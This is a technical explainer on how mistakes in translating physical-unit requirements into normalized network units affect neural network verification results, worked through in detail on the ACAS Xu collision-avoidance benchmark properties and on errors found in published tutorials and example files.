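# Input normalization mismatches in neural network verification properties

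## What a verifier proves and where normalization comes in

A neural network verifier checks whether a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given region. People state these conditions in physical units, such as feet, radians, feet per second or raw pixel values. But many networks receive and return network units, which are rescaled versions of the same quantities, usually numbers close to zero. The function that converts physical units into network units is called the normalization map, and someone has to apply it to the condition before the verifier can check it. A mistake in this step causes an input normalization mismatch, where the verifier returns a correct proof about the wrong physical situations.

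The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft (the intruder) relative to the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship), and it issues one of five advisories: four kinds of turn, and Clear-of-Conflict (COC), which means that no manoeuvre is needed. A prototype built from neural networks gives every advisory a score, and a low score is a good one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten requirements for this prototype. Under property 1, the score for COC must be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes verification problems to several provers, gives both the requirement and the numbers that a prover receives for it:

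| Quantity | Requirement | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | at least 55,947.691 ft | 0.6 to 0.6798577687 |
| Angle to intruder | any | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Heading of intruder | any | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Speed of ownship | at least 1,145 ft/s | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Speed of intruder | at most 60 ft/s | −0.5 to −0.45 |
| Score for COC | at most 1,500 | at most 3.9911256459 |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column could not tell that it concerned aircraft, or that 0.45 stands for 1,145 feet per second. The column also contains limits that are not in the requirement, such as 0.6798577687, which represents the greatest distance the networks cover.

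### Properties and answers

A property is a statement that every input in a given region produces an output meeting a given condition. For property 1 the region is a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each of five inputs, and the condition is one inequality on one output. A condition can also compare outputs, as in property 3 of Katz and colleagues, which requires that COC never have the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship.

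Testing cannot settle such a statement, because the box holds far more points than anyone could try, whereas a proof covers all of them. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues object that a network computes a continuous function, so faulty behaviour may lie between the simulated points.

A verification run can end in a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region whose output breaks the condition) or no answer. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows all three outcomes for property 2, which covers the same encounters as property 1 and requires that COC never be the worst-rated advisory. Across the prototype's 45 networks, the runs produced 4 proofs, 39 counterexamples and 2 timeouts.

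A timeout shows only that the prover did not finish within its time limit, so the property remains open. When CAISAR ran property 1 on one network with a ten-minute limit, the prover Marabou timed out, while nnenum proved the property. A counterexample is more informative, but a person still has to interpret it. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 networks and report that the behaviour, a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, turned out to be acceptable. Their counterexample to property 8, however, confirmed a discrepancy, already visible in simulations, between a network and the table of scores it should have reproduced, and the team announced that retraining would follow.

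Tools label these answers differently. CAISAR prints Valid, Invalid, Unknown or Timeout, while *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, uses SAFE, UNSAFE and UNKNOWN. Katz and colleagues report UNSAT for a property that holds and SAT for one that fails, because their solver searches for an input that lies in the region and breaks the condition. UNSAT, or "unsatisfiable", means that no such input exists.

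The field's annual competition follows the same convention and has fairly strict safeguards against wrong answers. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers also run every submitted counterexample through the network, and since 2026 they require its input to lie exactly within the stated bounds. These measures catch faulty verifiers but not faulty translations, because for ACAS Xu the network, the bounds and the counterexample are all in network units, and the check does not use the requirement in feet.

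The intended region is the set of physical situations that the requirement is about, here all encounters with a distant, slow intruder. The verified region is the set of physical situations that the query covers, found by converting its bounds back into feet and radians. A proof holds only for the verified region, so if that region leaves out part of the intended one, some encounters remain unchecked. If it extends beyond the intended region, the verifier may return a counterexample that doesn't violate the requirement.

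### The ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu networks were first built to compress a large table. The system's designers had used dynamic programming, an optimization method, to compute a score for each advisory in each of millions of possible encounters. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after thinning by a factor of 180, it needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics hardware. If a neural network approximates the table, only the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have to be stored.

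The version that became the benchmark consists of 45 small networks, which together occupy less than 3 megabytes. There is one for each combination of five previous advisories with nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). These two quantities select the network and are not inputs to it, so they need no rescaling. Each network then has five inputs:

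- the distance from ownship to intruder, in feet;
- the angle to the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians, counterclockwise;
- the heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, also in radians and counterclockwise;
- the speed of the ownship, in feet per second;
- the speed of the intruder, in feet per second.

The five outputs are scores for COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

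Each network has 300 nodes in six layers between its inputs and outputs, with about 13,300 weights and biases. An image classifier in the same competition has 138 million parameters. ACAS Xu is popular because its networks are small and have a clear physical meaning. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) call it one of the most widely used benchmarks for properties of a single network execution. It was still in the competition in 2026. Ladner and colleagues count 186 instances, each of which is one property on one network with a time limit. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each.

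Verifiers have become much faster on these problems. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days, to prove property 1 on 41 networks, and their verifier timed out on the other four. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance. The requirements have not changed, and anyone who reuses an existing query file for one of them also relies on somebody's translation of that requirement into network units.

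### Why developers rescale, and by how much

The distance to the intruder can reach 60,760 feet, more than 19,000 times the largest possible angle, π radians. *Numerical data*, part of Google's machine learning course, explains that such gaps can slow training. Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps, and when inputs have very different ranges, the steps can overshoot back and forth. The course adds that more advanced training methods such as Adam protect against this to some degree. Julian and colleagues rescaled both the inputs and the scores to zero mean and unit range so that the network would train more quickly.

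Rescaling is a convenience for training, but it has a lasting effect. The weights come to fit the rescaled numbers, and from then on the network gives meaningful scores only for inputs that have gone through the same map. For each input of ACAS Xu the map is

z = (x − offset) / divisor

where x is the value in physical units and z the value in network units. To go back, one multiplies by the divisor and adds the offset: x = z × divisor + offset. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the constants for the inputs, along with the range of each input before and after rescaling. The last row of the table holds the constants for the scores, as they stand in the network files.

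| Quantity | Range in physical units | Offset | Divisor | Range in network units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 19791.091 | 60261 | −0.3284 to 0.6799 |
| Angle to intruder | −π to π rad | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Heading of intruder | −π to π rad | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Speed of ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 650 | 1100 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Speed of intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 | 1200 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
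| Score (all five outputs) | – | 7.5189 | 373.94992 | – |

For example, the ownship's lowest speed, 100 feet per second, normalizes to (100 − 650) / 1,100 = −0.5, the lower end of the range in the last column.

To convert a network's output score back to the scale of the original table, one multiplies it by 373.94992 and adds 7.5189. An output of 1 corresponds to a score of about 381.47. The same two constants apply to all five advisories.

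For four of the five inputs, the two angles and the two speeds, the offset is the midpoint of the physical range and the divisor is its width, so a person could reconstruct these constants from the smallest and largest values. This fails for the fifth input, the distance between the two aircraft. The midpoint of its range is 30,380 feet, but the true offset is 19,791.091, and the width is 60,760 feet, which is 499 more than the true divisor. Because the shortcut works for the other four inputs, it is easy to trust it for distance too.

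### Where the constants are

The ACAS Xu networks first circulated in the .nnet format, a plain-text format that dates from 2016 and was made for collision-avoidance networks. A .nnet file opens with a header. After some comment lines and the sizes of the layers come four lines of constants:

1. the minimum value of each input;
2. the maximum value of each input;
3. the offsets, under the name "mean", with one value per input and one for all outputs together;
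4. the divisors, under the name "range", arranged in the same way.

The weights and biases follow. The minimum and maximum lines record the span of the training data, and a program can use them to keep inputs inside that span. The formula for z does not use them. The divisor is called the "range", which a newcomer could easily mistake for the difference between the maximum and the minimum.

Most verification work today uses two other formats, ONNX for the networks and VNN-LIB for the properties, which consist of bounds on the inputs and constraints on the outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that properties are deliberately kept separate from networks so that a verifier can work directly on the file that runs in deployment. This separation is awkward for normalization. A .nnet file stores the normalization constants a few lines above the weights, but a VNN-LIB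 file refers to the inputs of a network in another file, and whoever writes it has to choose the right numbers without those constants in front of them. The new version of the language requires the writer to declare each input's number type and shape, which prevents some confusions, but its grammar has no place for a unit, so bounds of 0.45 and 1,145 are equally valid.

The network file may not apply the map either. The competition's ONNX networks leave it out, as MathWorks points out, although another version in circulation takes physical units directly. For the competition's networks, the surrounding code has to rescale the inputs. Sheikhi and Bak describe this code for a simulation in which the system issues an advisory once per second. The program first converts the positions and headings of the two aircraft into a distance and two angles. It then rescales the five inputs, runs the network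 and picks the advisory with the lowest score. A verifier that receives only the network file checks only the network's computation, so whoever writes the property has to rescale every bound in it separately, using the same constants.

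## Translating an input region into network units

### The correctness condition

Suppose a requirement covers a set P of physical situations, such as all encounters with a distant, slow intruder. For each situation x in P, the deployed system applies its normalization map n, so the network receives n(x). The verifier proves that the output meets the required condition for every network input in a set B. This proof applies to x only if n(x) is in B.

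For the proof to apply to the whole intended region, B must contain n(x) for every x in P. The set of all these points is the image of P under n, or n(P) for short. The correctness condition for the input side of a translation is therefore

n(P) ⊆ B

The query must cover the image of the intended region under the deployed system's normalization map. Equivalently, the verified region, which is B converted back into physical units, must contain the intended region. The map must be the deployed one because it determines which numbers reach the network in flight. Translating the bounds with even slightly different constants gives a different image.

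Translating the input region is one step in a longer argument. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) models a complete solution as u ∘ f ∘ e, where e turns the problem into a vector, the network f maps that vector to another, and u turns the result into an answer. In ACAS Xu, e includes the normalization map, and u includes choosing the advisory with the lowest score. A neural network verifier supplies only a lemma about f. The full argument also needs a lemma that extends this result to u ∘ f ∘ e and another about the surrounding program.

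Researchers use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between a property about the problem and a property about the vectors the network receives. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) say in *The CAISAR Platform* that the gap arises because VNN-LIB files do not specify how inputs are transformed. Roy and colleagues formally define the syntax, types and semantics of a query for version 2.0 of the format, which makes B precise but does not supply P or n.

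B can be written in two ways, and an example file from CAISAR contains both. The first version ranges over network inputs, converts each one back into feet and radians, and keeps those that satisfy the requirement's premise. The second ranges over physical inputs that satisfy the premise, normalizes them, and passes them to the network. For ACAS Xu, the two versions describe the same set because every network input corresponds to exactly one physical input. If the normalization map were not one-to-one, some network inputs would correspond to several physical inputs, so the conversion back would be ambiguous.

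### Why a box stays a box

Most ACAS Xu properties have a box as their input region, with a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each input. Take one input x with l ≤ x ≤ u. Subtracting the offset from all three terms preserves the inequalities, and so does dividing by the divisor, provided that the divisor is positive. This gives

(l − offset) / divisor ≤ z ≤ (u − offset) / divisor

Both steps are reversible, so z lies between the new bounds exactly when x lies between the old ones. This holds for each of the five inputs separately, so the original box maps precisely onto another box.

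A program needs to translate only two of the 32 corners of a five-dimensional box, the one with all the lower bounds and the one with all the upper bounds. The code in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* calls one rescaling function on each of these two corners. DNNV's *Examples*, the documentation of another verification framework, takes the same approach in a few lines of Python.

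The argument relies on two features of the ACAS Xu map. One is that every divisor is positive. A negative divisor would reverse the inequalities, so the translated lower bound would exceed the upper bound unless the two were swapped. Without the swap, the property would hold vacuously because no input could satisfy both bounds, and a verifier could prove it immediately.

The other feature is that each network input depends on a single physical input. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) uses a small example where this fails, in which the network receives the sum and difference of two quantities, x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1. If a0 and a1 each range from 0 to 1, the possible network inputs form a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). Translating only the lowest and highest corners of the original square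 gives (0, 0) and (2, 0). The box between those points is a line segment on which x1 is always zero, so a proof about it would cover only cases where a0 equals a1.

Regions slightly more complicated than a box are still easy to translate. Property 6 of Katz and colleagues concerns intruders at an angle of at least 0.7 radians to either side, so its region consists of two boxes. Each is translated separately, with 0.7 / 2π ≈ 0.1114 as the inner limit on one side and −0.1114 on the other. Property 4 requires the intruder's heading to be exactly 0, so its region is a box with zero width in that dimension. CAISAR now writes this equality as a pair of inequalities with the same bound.

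### Property 1, line by line

Property 1 limits the COC score to 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Its premise contains three numbers, and the constants from the network files turn them into network units as follows:

- distance: (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 36,156.6 / 60,261 = 0.6
- speed of ownship: (1,145 − 650) / 1,100 = 495 / 1,100 = 0.45
- speed of intruder: (60 − 600) / 1,200 = −540 / 1,200 = −0.45

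All three constraints are one-sided, so the other limits in the query come from the range the networks cover. For instance, the upper limit on the distance is 60,760 feet, which becomes 40,968.909 / 60,261 ≈ 0.67986 in network units.

Taken literally, the query is therefore narrower than the requirement. An intruder at 61,000 feet is distant, but its distance normalizes to about 0.684, which lies outside the box. One of the test encounters in MathWorks' introduction to the networks starts with the aircraft even farther apart, at 87,472 feet, or about 1.123 in network units. Property 1 would not apply to that encounter because the intruder is fast, but a slow intruder could be just as far away.

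One reasonable way to deal with this is to state the upper limit in the requirement, so that the intended region also ends at 60,760 feet. Another is for the deployed system to replace any greater distance with 60,760 before it normalizes. The replacement is then part of the map n, and the query covers those encounters too. The choice should be deliberate, because the published properties treat the limit differently. Property 6 of Katz and colleagues runs up to 62,000 feet, or about 0.7004 when normalized, which is beyond the networks' stated range.

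### Where 55,947.691 feet comes from

A threshold of 55,947.691 feet is strangely precise for a requirement about an intruder that is "distant". Katz and colleagues give the number without explaining it. The most likely explanation is that somebody chose 0.6 in network units and converted it into feet:

0.6 × 60,261 + 19,791.091 = 55,947.691

This is an inference, but the arithmetic strongly supports it. The result matches the published threshold to the last decimal, and the .691 ending is the sum of the .091 in the offset and the .6 in 36,156.6. Multiples of 0.1 in network units are 6,026.1 feet apart, so a threshold picked to the nearest thousandth of a foot for unrelated reasons would have had about a one in six million chance of matching one exactly.

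The speeds are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In network units they are 0.45 and −0.45, which mark the top 5 per cent of the ownship's speed range and the bottom 5 per cent of the intruder's. A limit of 60 feet per second would also be a natural choice in physical units, but 1,145 would be unusual.

Later files are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Alberti (2021), in *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax*, states the property with the values 0.6, 0.45 and −0.45 and no physical units. That file came four years after the published requirement, so it can't show which version came first. The CAISAR tutorial traces its normalized bounds to the repository of Katz and colleagues, which suggests that the original team also ran its queries in network units.

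If the inference is right, there is no point in looking for an aeronautical reason for the threshold. If the property were reused for a new network whose training data gave a different offset, the old query value of 0.6 would stand for a different distance, and 55,947.691 feet would convert to a less round number. Anyone reusing the property would have to choose which value to keep, and for a safety requirement it should be the distance in feet.

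### Property 3, line by line

Property 3 says COC must not have the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. The property's distances and angles are round numbers in physical units but not in network units, so they were presumably chosen in physical units and then converted to network units, as is usual.

| Input | Requirement | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
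| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | −18,291.091 / 60,261 ≈ −0.30353 | −17,991.091 / 60,261 ≈ −0.29855 |
| Angle to intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −0.06 / 2π ≈ −0.00955 | 0.06 / 2π ≈ 0.00955 |
| Heading of intruder | at least 3.10 rad | 3.10 / 2π ≈ 0.49338 | π / 2π = 0.5 |
| Speed of ownship | at least 980 ft/s | 330 / 1,100 = 0.3 | 550 / 1,100 = 0.5 |
| Speed of intruder | at least 960 ft/s | 360 / 1,200 = 0.3 | 600 / 1,200 = 0.5 |

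CAISAR gives the same bounds to ten decimal places. DNNV leaves the physical numbers in the property file and lets the program do the subtraction and division. Its author still had to fill in the missing upper limits by hand, with 3.141593 for the heading and 1,200 for each speed.

The negative normalized distances mean that the aircraft are closer together than the offset of 19,791.091 feet. The interval is narrow, about 0.005 wide on an axis about 1 long. The encounter is physically extreme, which is hard to see from the normalized values −0.29855 and 0.3. The aircraft approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they would meet in less than a second.

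Property 3 has a gap unrelated to normalization. Its description of an intruder "moving towards the ownship" fits headings of −3.12 and 3.12 radians equally well, because the two are the same angular distance from π in opposite directions. But the published bound of at least 3.10 admits only the positive heading, so the region omits the negative one even when translated correctly into network units.

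In the last two rows, both speeds have the lower bound 0.3, but one bound stands for 980 feet per second and the other for 960. Someone who reads only the query could mistake them for equal speeds. They differ because the two inputs have different offsets and divisors. This difference in scaling does no harm in a box, where each bound applies to its own input, but it becomes a problem when a requirement compares inputs with each other.

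### Constraints that link inputs

Consider a requirement that applies whenever the ownship is at least as fast as the intruder. Number the network inputs in their usual order, so that z4 is the ownship's normalized speed and z5 the intruder's. (CAISAR's files count from zero and call them x3 and x4.) The physical speeds are

v_own = 1,100·z4 + 650 and v_int = 1,200·z5 + 600

Substituting these into v_own ≥ v_int gives the correct constraint:

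1,100·z4 + 650 ≥ 1,200·z5 + 600

It is tempting to write z4 ≥ z5 instead, which looks like the same comparison in the other units. Converting it back shows what it means:

(v_own − 650) / 1,100 ≥ (v_int − 600) / 1,200

v_own ≥ 100 + (11/12)·v_int

For an intruder at 600 feet per second, the naive constraint requires an ownship speed of at least 650. An ownship at 620 is faster than the intruder, so the requirement applies, but its normalized speed is about −0.027 and the intruder's is 0. The naive constraint therefore wrongly excludes the encounter. The naive and correct limits are the same only when the intruder flies at its maximum of 1,200 feet per second. At every lower speed, the naive limit is too strict wherever it has any effect. Over the whole range of speeds, it removes one thirteenth (about 7.7 per cent) of the combinations that the requirement covers.

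The same mistake has the opposite effect if the requirement concerns intruders that are at least as fast as the ownship. The naive constraint, z5 ≥ z4, then admits encounters it should exclude, including the one with the ownship at 620 and the intruder at 600.

The correct method works for any linear constraint: replace every physical quantity with its divisor times z plus its offset, then collect the terms. For two aircraft flying straight at each other, "no more than 10 seconds until they meet" means that the distance is at most 10 times the sum of the speeds. In network units this becomes

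60,261·z1 + 19,791.091 ≤ 10 × (1,100·z4 + 650 + 1,200·z5 + 600)

60,261·z1 − 11,000·z4 − 12,000·z5 ≤ −7,291.091

The constraint is still linear, so the region still has flat sides. The coefficients now contain the divisors, and the constant on the right contains all the offsets. A condition on how far the intruder is ahead of the ownship, measured along the ownship's heading, would be harder because it involves the distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle, which is not linear in either set of units.

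Daggitt and colleagues automate this substitution in a compiler. A person writes the requirement in user variables, but a VNN-LIB query may contain only network variables. The compiler takes the equations relating the two kinds of variable, solves them for the user variables, and substitutes the solutions into every constraint. A linear equation solver is sufficient when the map is linear, as it is here, but nonlinear transformations, such as quadratic ones, need a more powerful solver.

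The VNN-LIB language permits sums and products in its constraints, so a query can include the correct speed comparison directly. But some verification functions, such as the one MathWorks uses, accept only a lower and an upper bound for each input. The smallest box containing every encounter where the ownship is at least as fast as the other aircraft spans the full range of both speeds, so it also includes every encounter where the ownship is slower. Many small boxes can cover the region more closely, but those along its sloping edge must extend slightly beyond it to avoid leaving gaps.

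### When the two regions differ

A verification result can still be useful when the translation is imperfect. Its usefulness depends on how the verified region relates to the intended one and on whether the verifier returned a proof or a counterexample.

| Verified region | A proof | A counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| equals the intended region | transfers | transfers |
| contains it and extends further | transfers | may be spurious |
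| covers only part of it and nothing else | leaves cases unchecked | transfers |
| partly overlaps it | holds only for the overlap | may be spurious |
| has no point in common with it | has no bearing on the requirement | has no bearing on the requirement |

"Transfers" here refers to the input region alone, and assumes that the output condition is correct.

A verified region that is too large is the safer error, because a condition that holds for every encounter in a larger set also holds for every encounter in the smaller one. However, the larger property is harder to prove, and its only counterexamples may lie outside the intended region. The tutorial for Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, reports such a counterexample to property 3, with an intruder heading of 3.09999732 radians in physical units. The requirement starts at 3.10, so the point is outside the intended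 region by less than three millionths of a radian and does not, strictly speaking, violate the requirement.

The verdict was still right here. The tutorial uses one of three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of their tests of property 3, and MathWorks found violations on all three. But a spurious counterexample doesn't show whether a property holds, so someone has to search again within the correct bounds.

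A region that is too small has the reverse effect. Any counterexample in it is also a counterexample to the requirement, but a proof may not cover the encounters that fail. Katz and colleagues describe the same asymmetry when they consider shrinking a variable's range slightly at both ends to speed up their solver's search. A solution in the smaller range also solves the original problem, but the original problem may have a solution even if the smaller range has none. The naive speed constraint z4 ≥ z5 has the same effect, although it removes a much larger part of the region.

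Partial overlap usually occurs when an error shifts a region instead of stretching or shrinking it. If the requirement covers 1,500 to 1,800 feet and the query covers 1,600 to 1,900, a proof leaves 1,500 to 1,600 feet unchecked, and a counterexample at 1,850 feet is outside the requirement.

Published descriptions of the same property can have no encounters in common. Property 4 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship, whose speed is at least 1,000 feet per second. In 2017, Katz and colleagues put the intruder's speed between 700 and 800 feet per second, or about 0.083 to 0.167 in network units. MathWorks' table of the competition's properties puts it between 0 and 400 feet per second, or −0.5 to about −0.167. Both ranges match the verbal description, but a proof based on the table would not cover any encounter from the 2017 version, even if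 the arithmetic were correct.

A doubtful counterexample is easy to check by converting it back into physical units and comparing it with each line of the requirement's premise. If it satisfies every line, it lies in the intended region, even if the query has other errors. A doubtful proof takes more work because the cases it missed must be proved separately. For the naive speed constraint, these are the encounters with z4 < z5 and 1,100·z4 + 650 ≥ 1,200·z5 + 600. If a second query over these encounters also produces a proof, the two results together cover every encounter in which the ownship is at least as fast as the intruder.

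## Wrong and rounded constants

A query can apply the right formula and still cover the wrong encounters because one of its constants is off. Suppose the deployed system normalizes with an offset o and a divisor d, while the person writing the query uses o′ and d′. A bound x then enters the query as (x − o′) / d′, and to the deployed system that number stands for the physical value

x′ = o + (d / d′) × (x − o′)

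If only the offset is wrong, every bound moves by the same amount, o − o′. If only the divisor is wrong, the region shrinks or stretches around the offset, and each bound moves in proportion to its distance from the offset. A spot check at an ownship speed of 650 feet per second, which is the offset for that input, would therefore pass with any divisor.

### The ownship's speed in the Vehicle tutorial

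*The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023) uses property 3 to teach the Vehicle specification language. As of September 2025, its ACAS Xu chapter has the correct offsets for all five inputs, but the code calculates each divisor as the input's maximum minus its minimum. For the ownship's speed, it sets these to 1,200 and 0, which gives a divisor of 1,200 instead of the networks' 1,100.

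The networks cover ownship speeds from 100 feet per second upwards, so the minimum should have been 100 rather than 0, which would have given the right divisor. The chapter's offset of 650 also suggests a mistake, since it is the midpoint of 100 and 1,200, whereas the midpoint of 0 and 1,200 is 600.

Property 3 requires an ownship speed of at least 980, and the range of the networks ends at 1,200. The tutorial's map turns these limits into

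- (980 − 650) / 1,200 = 0.275
- (1,200 − 650) / 1,200 ≈ 0.4583

Converting them back with the networks' own constants gives

- 0.275 × 1,100 + 650 = 952.5 ft/s
- 0.4583 × 1,100 + 650 ≈ 1,154.2 ft/s

If the tutorial's file, acasXu_1_7.onnx, holds the standard network, the query includes speeds from 952.5 to 980 feet per second, which are outside the requirement, and omits about the top fifth of the intended interval (45.8 feet per second). A proof would have left the omitted speeds unchecked.

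The chapter's exercises ask readers to write property 1, and then all ten properties in a single file. A reader who reused the map would get these ownship speeds:

| Property | Intended speeds (ft/s) | Speeds covered (ft/s) | Share of intended speeds covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1,145 to 1,200 | 1,103.75 to 1,154.2 | 17% |
| 3 | 980 to 1,200 | 952.5 to 1,154.2 | 79% |
| 4 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 970.8 to 1,154.2 | 77% |
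| 5 | 100 to 400 | 145.8 to 420.8 | 85% |
| 6 and 7 | 100 to 1,200 | 145.8 to 1,154.2 | 92% |
| 8 | 600 to 1,200 | 604.2 to 1,154.2 | 92% |
| 9 | 100 to 150 | 145.8 to 191.7 | 8% |
| 10 | 900 to 1,200 | 879.2 to 1,154.2 | 85% |

The same wrong constant removes a twelfth of the speeds from property 8 and eleven twelfths from property 9. It affects properties 1, 2 and 9 most because their intervals are narrow and lie near the ends of the speed range, far from the offset. Property 1 keeps only the speeds from 1,145 to 1,154.2, one sixth of its interval. No property written with this map can cover an ownship speed above 1,154.2, because the file also caps the input at 1,200.

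The distance, by contrast, has the right divisor, but only because the file gives the maximum distance as 60,261 feet instead of 60,760. This doesn't affect property 3, where the distance ends at 1,800 feet. In property 1, the region would end 499 feet too early and omit about a tenth of the intended distances, in addition to the missing speeds.

Changing the ownship's minimum speed from 0 to 100 would correct the divisor for speed, but no such change can correct the one for distance, because the correct minimum and maximum distances don't differ by the required 60,261. It is safer to copy the divisors from the network file into a separate list and use the minima and maxima only as limits, as the .nnet format does.

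### A counterexample that looks right

The tutorial runs property 3 on the network for a previous advisory of COC and 60 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. The prover, Marabou, finds a counterexample, and Vehicle converts it into physical units before printing it. Applying the tutorial's map to the printed values recovers the numbers in network units, and the networks' own constants show what encounter those numbers stand for:

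| Input | Value printed | Network units | Value on the networks' own scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,799.988667 ft | −0.298553 | 1,799.988667 ft |
| Angle to intruder | 0.05695078 rad | 0.009064 | 0.05695079 rad |
| Heading of intruder | 3.09999732 rad | 0.493380 | 3.09999797 rad |
| Speed of ownship | 980 ft/s | 0.275 | 952.5 ft/s |
| Speed of intruder | 960 ft/s | 0.3 | 960 ft/s |

The printed speed of 980 feet per second exactly matches the requirement's limit because Vehicle used the same wrong divisor in both directions and the errors cancelled. The match therefore doesn't show that the translation worked. On the networks' own scale, the ownship flies at 952.5 feet per second, too slowly for property 3 to apply. Converting a counterexample back into physical units is a good check only if the constants come from the network file rather than the specification under test.

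All five numbers in network units have at most six decimal places, which would be very unlikely unless a program had rounded them. Rounding also explains why the heading falls just short of 3.10. Under the tutorial's map, the exact limit would be about 0.4933804, which rounds to 0.493380 at six places. The numbers are consistent with rounding either when Vehicle wrote the bounds or when Marabou printed its solution.

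This does not change the tutorial's verdict, because MathWorks also found a violation on this network. The printed point may be close to a real counterexample. One could test this by replaying it with an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second and a heading of at least 3.10, such as with network inputs of −0.298553, 0.009064, 0.493381, 0.3 and 0.3. If COC still has the lowest score, that point violates property 3.

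### Metres and feet

The comments in the tutorial's code label the distance in metres and the speeds in metres per second, but the networks use feet and feet per second, according to the appendix of Katz and colleagues and the labels in NNV's tutorial. The wrong labels don't affect the result, because the compiler ignores comments and the thresholds are correct for feet. The thresholds would make little sense as metric values, because 980 metres per second is about 3,215 feet per second, well over twice the greatest speed the networks cover.

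The comments cause harm when somebody relies on them. A careful reader who knows that property 3 starts at 1,500 feet might "correct" the limits to 457.2 and 548.64, which are 1,500 and 1,800 feet in metres. The query would then cover distances from about 457 to 549 feet, all outside the range in the requirement.

If a new requirement is written in metres but the query reads the number as feet, the effect depends on whether the distance is a minimum or a maximum. For a requirement about intruders at least 3,000 metres away, entering 3,000 makes the query start at 3,000 feet, or 914 metres. The query then covers more than the required range, so a proof still holds for the requirement. For a requirement about intruders within 3,000 metres, the same entry makes the query stop at 914 metres, leaving distances between 914 and 3,000 metres unchecked.

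### Maximum minus minimum for the distance

Many normalization schemes do divide by the maximum minus the minimum, so a writer may well compute the divisor for distance as 60,760 − 0 = 60,760. The true value, 60,261, is only 0.8 per cent smaller. Property 1's lower limit of 55,947.691 feet then becomes

36,156.6 / 60,760 ≈ 0.59507

which stands for about 55,650.8 feet. The threshold has moved by 297 feet, in the harmless direction, because the region now starts earlier than it needs to. But the upper limit moves inwards too. The 60,760 feet at the end of the range normalize to 0.67427, which stands for about 60,423.5 feet, so a proof wouldn't cover the last 336 feet.

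In property 3, the same small error leaves out half of the distances. The property's limits are far below the offset, so the error moves them up, from 1,500 to about 1,650 feet and from 1,800 to about 1,948 feet. The region is only 300 feet long, so a shift of roughly 150 feet matters much more than it would in a region thousands of feet long. A proof would omit every encounter between 1,500 and 1,650 feet, the closest ones that the requirement covers.

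The effect of a wrong or rounded constant depends on how far it moves each bound relative to the width of the input region in that dimension. The percentage error in the constant predicts this effect poorly.

The distance offset can cause a similar error. Using the midpoint of the range, 30,380 feet, instead of 19,791.091 moves every distance bound down by about 10,589 feet. The query for property 3 would then run from −9,089 to −8,789 feet, which is impossible. In network units the lower bound is about −0.479, which looks normal among values between −0.5 and 0.5. Only a comparison with −0.3284, the lowest possible distance, reveals the error. For property 1 the query would cover 45,359 to 50,171 feet. These distances are all possible, but the intended region starts more than 5,000 feet beyond them.

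### An offset without its decimals

One of CAISAR's example files contains a much smaller error. *Use program syntax in ACAS Xu example specification* (Alberti, 2024) gives the distance offset as 19,791.0 instead of 19,791.091. The file's other constants are more precise, and it writes the output divisor to 40 decimal places, which is the exact value of the 64-bit number nearest to 373.94992. The ownship's divisor is 1,100, which is correct.

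Dropping the .091 moves every distance bound up by 0.091 feet, or about an inch. Property 1 starts at 55,947.782 feet instead of 55,947.691, and property 3 covers 1,500.091 to 1,800.091 feet. In network units the shift is about 0.0000015.

The file contains two versions of each property, one over network inputs and one over physical inputs. Both use this offset, so they agree with each other and omit the same inch. As with the Vehicle counterexample, comparing two calculations that share a constant can't reveal an error in that constant.

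An inch is surely much less than the uncertainty in any measured distance between two aircraft, so for practical purposes the property is the same. But a verifier normally doesn't report the margin by which a property holds, so its result doesn't show whether the property also holds in the missing inch.

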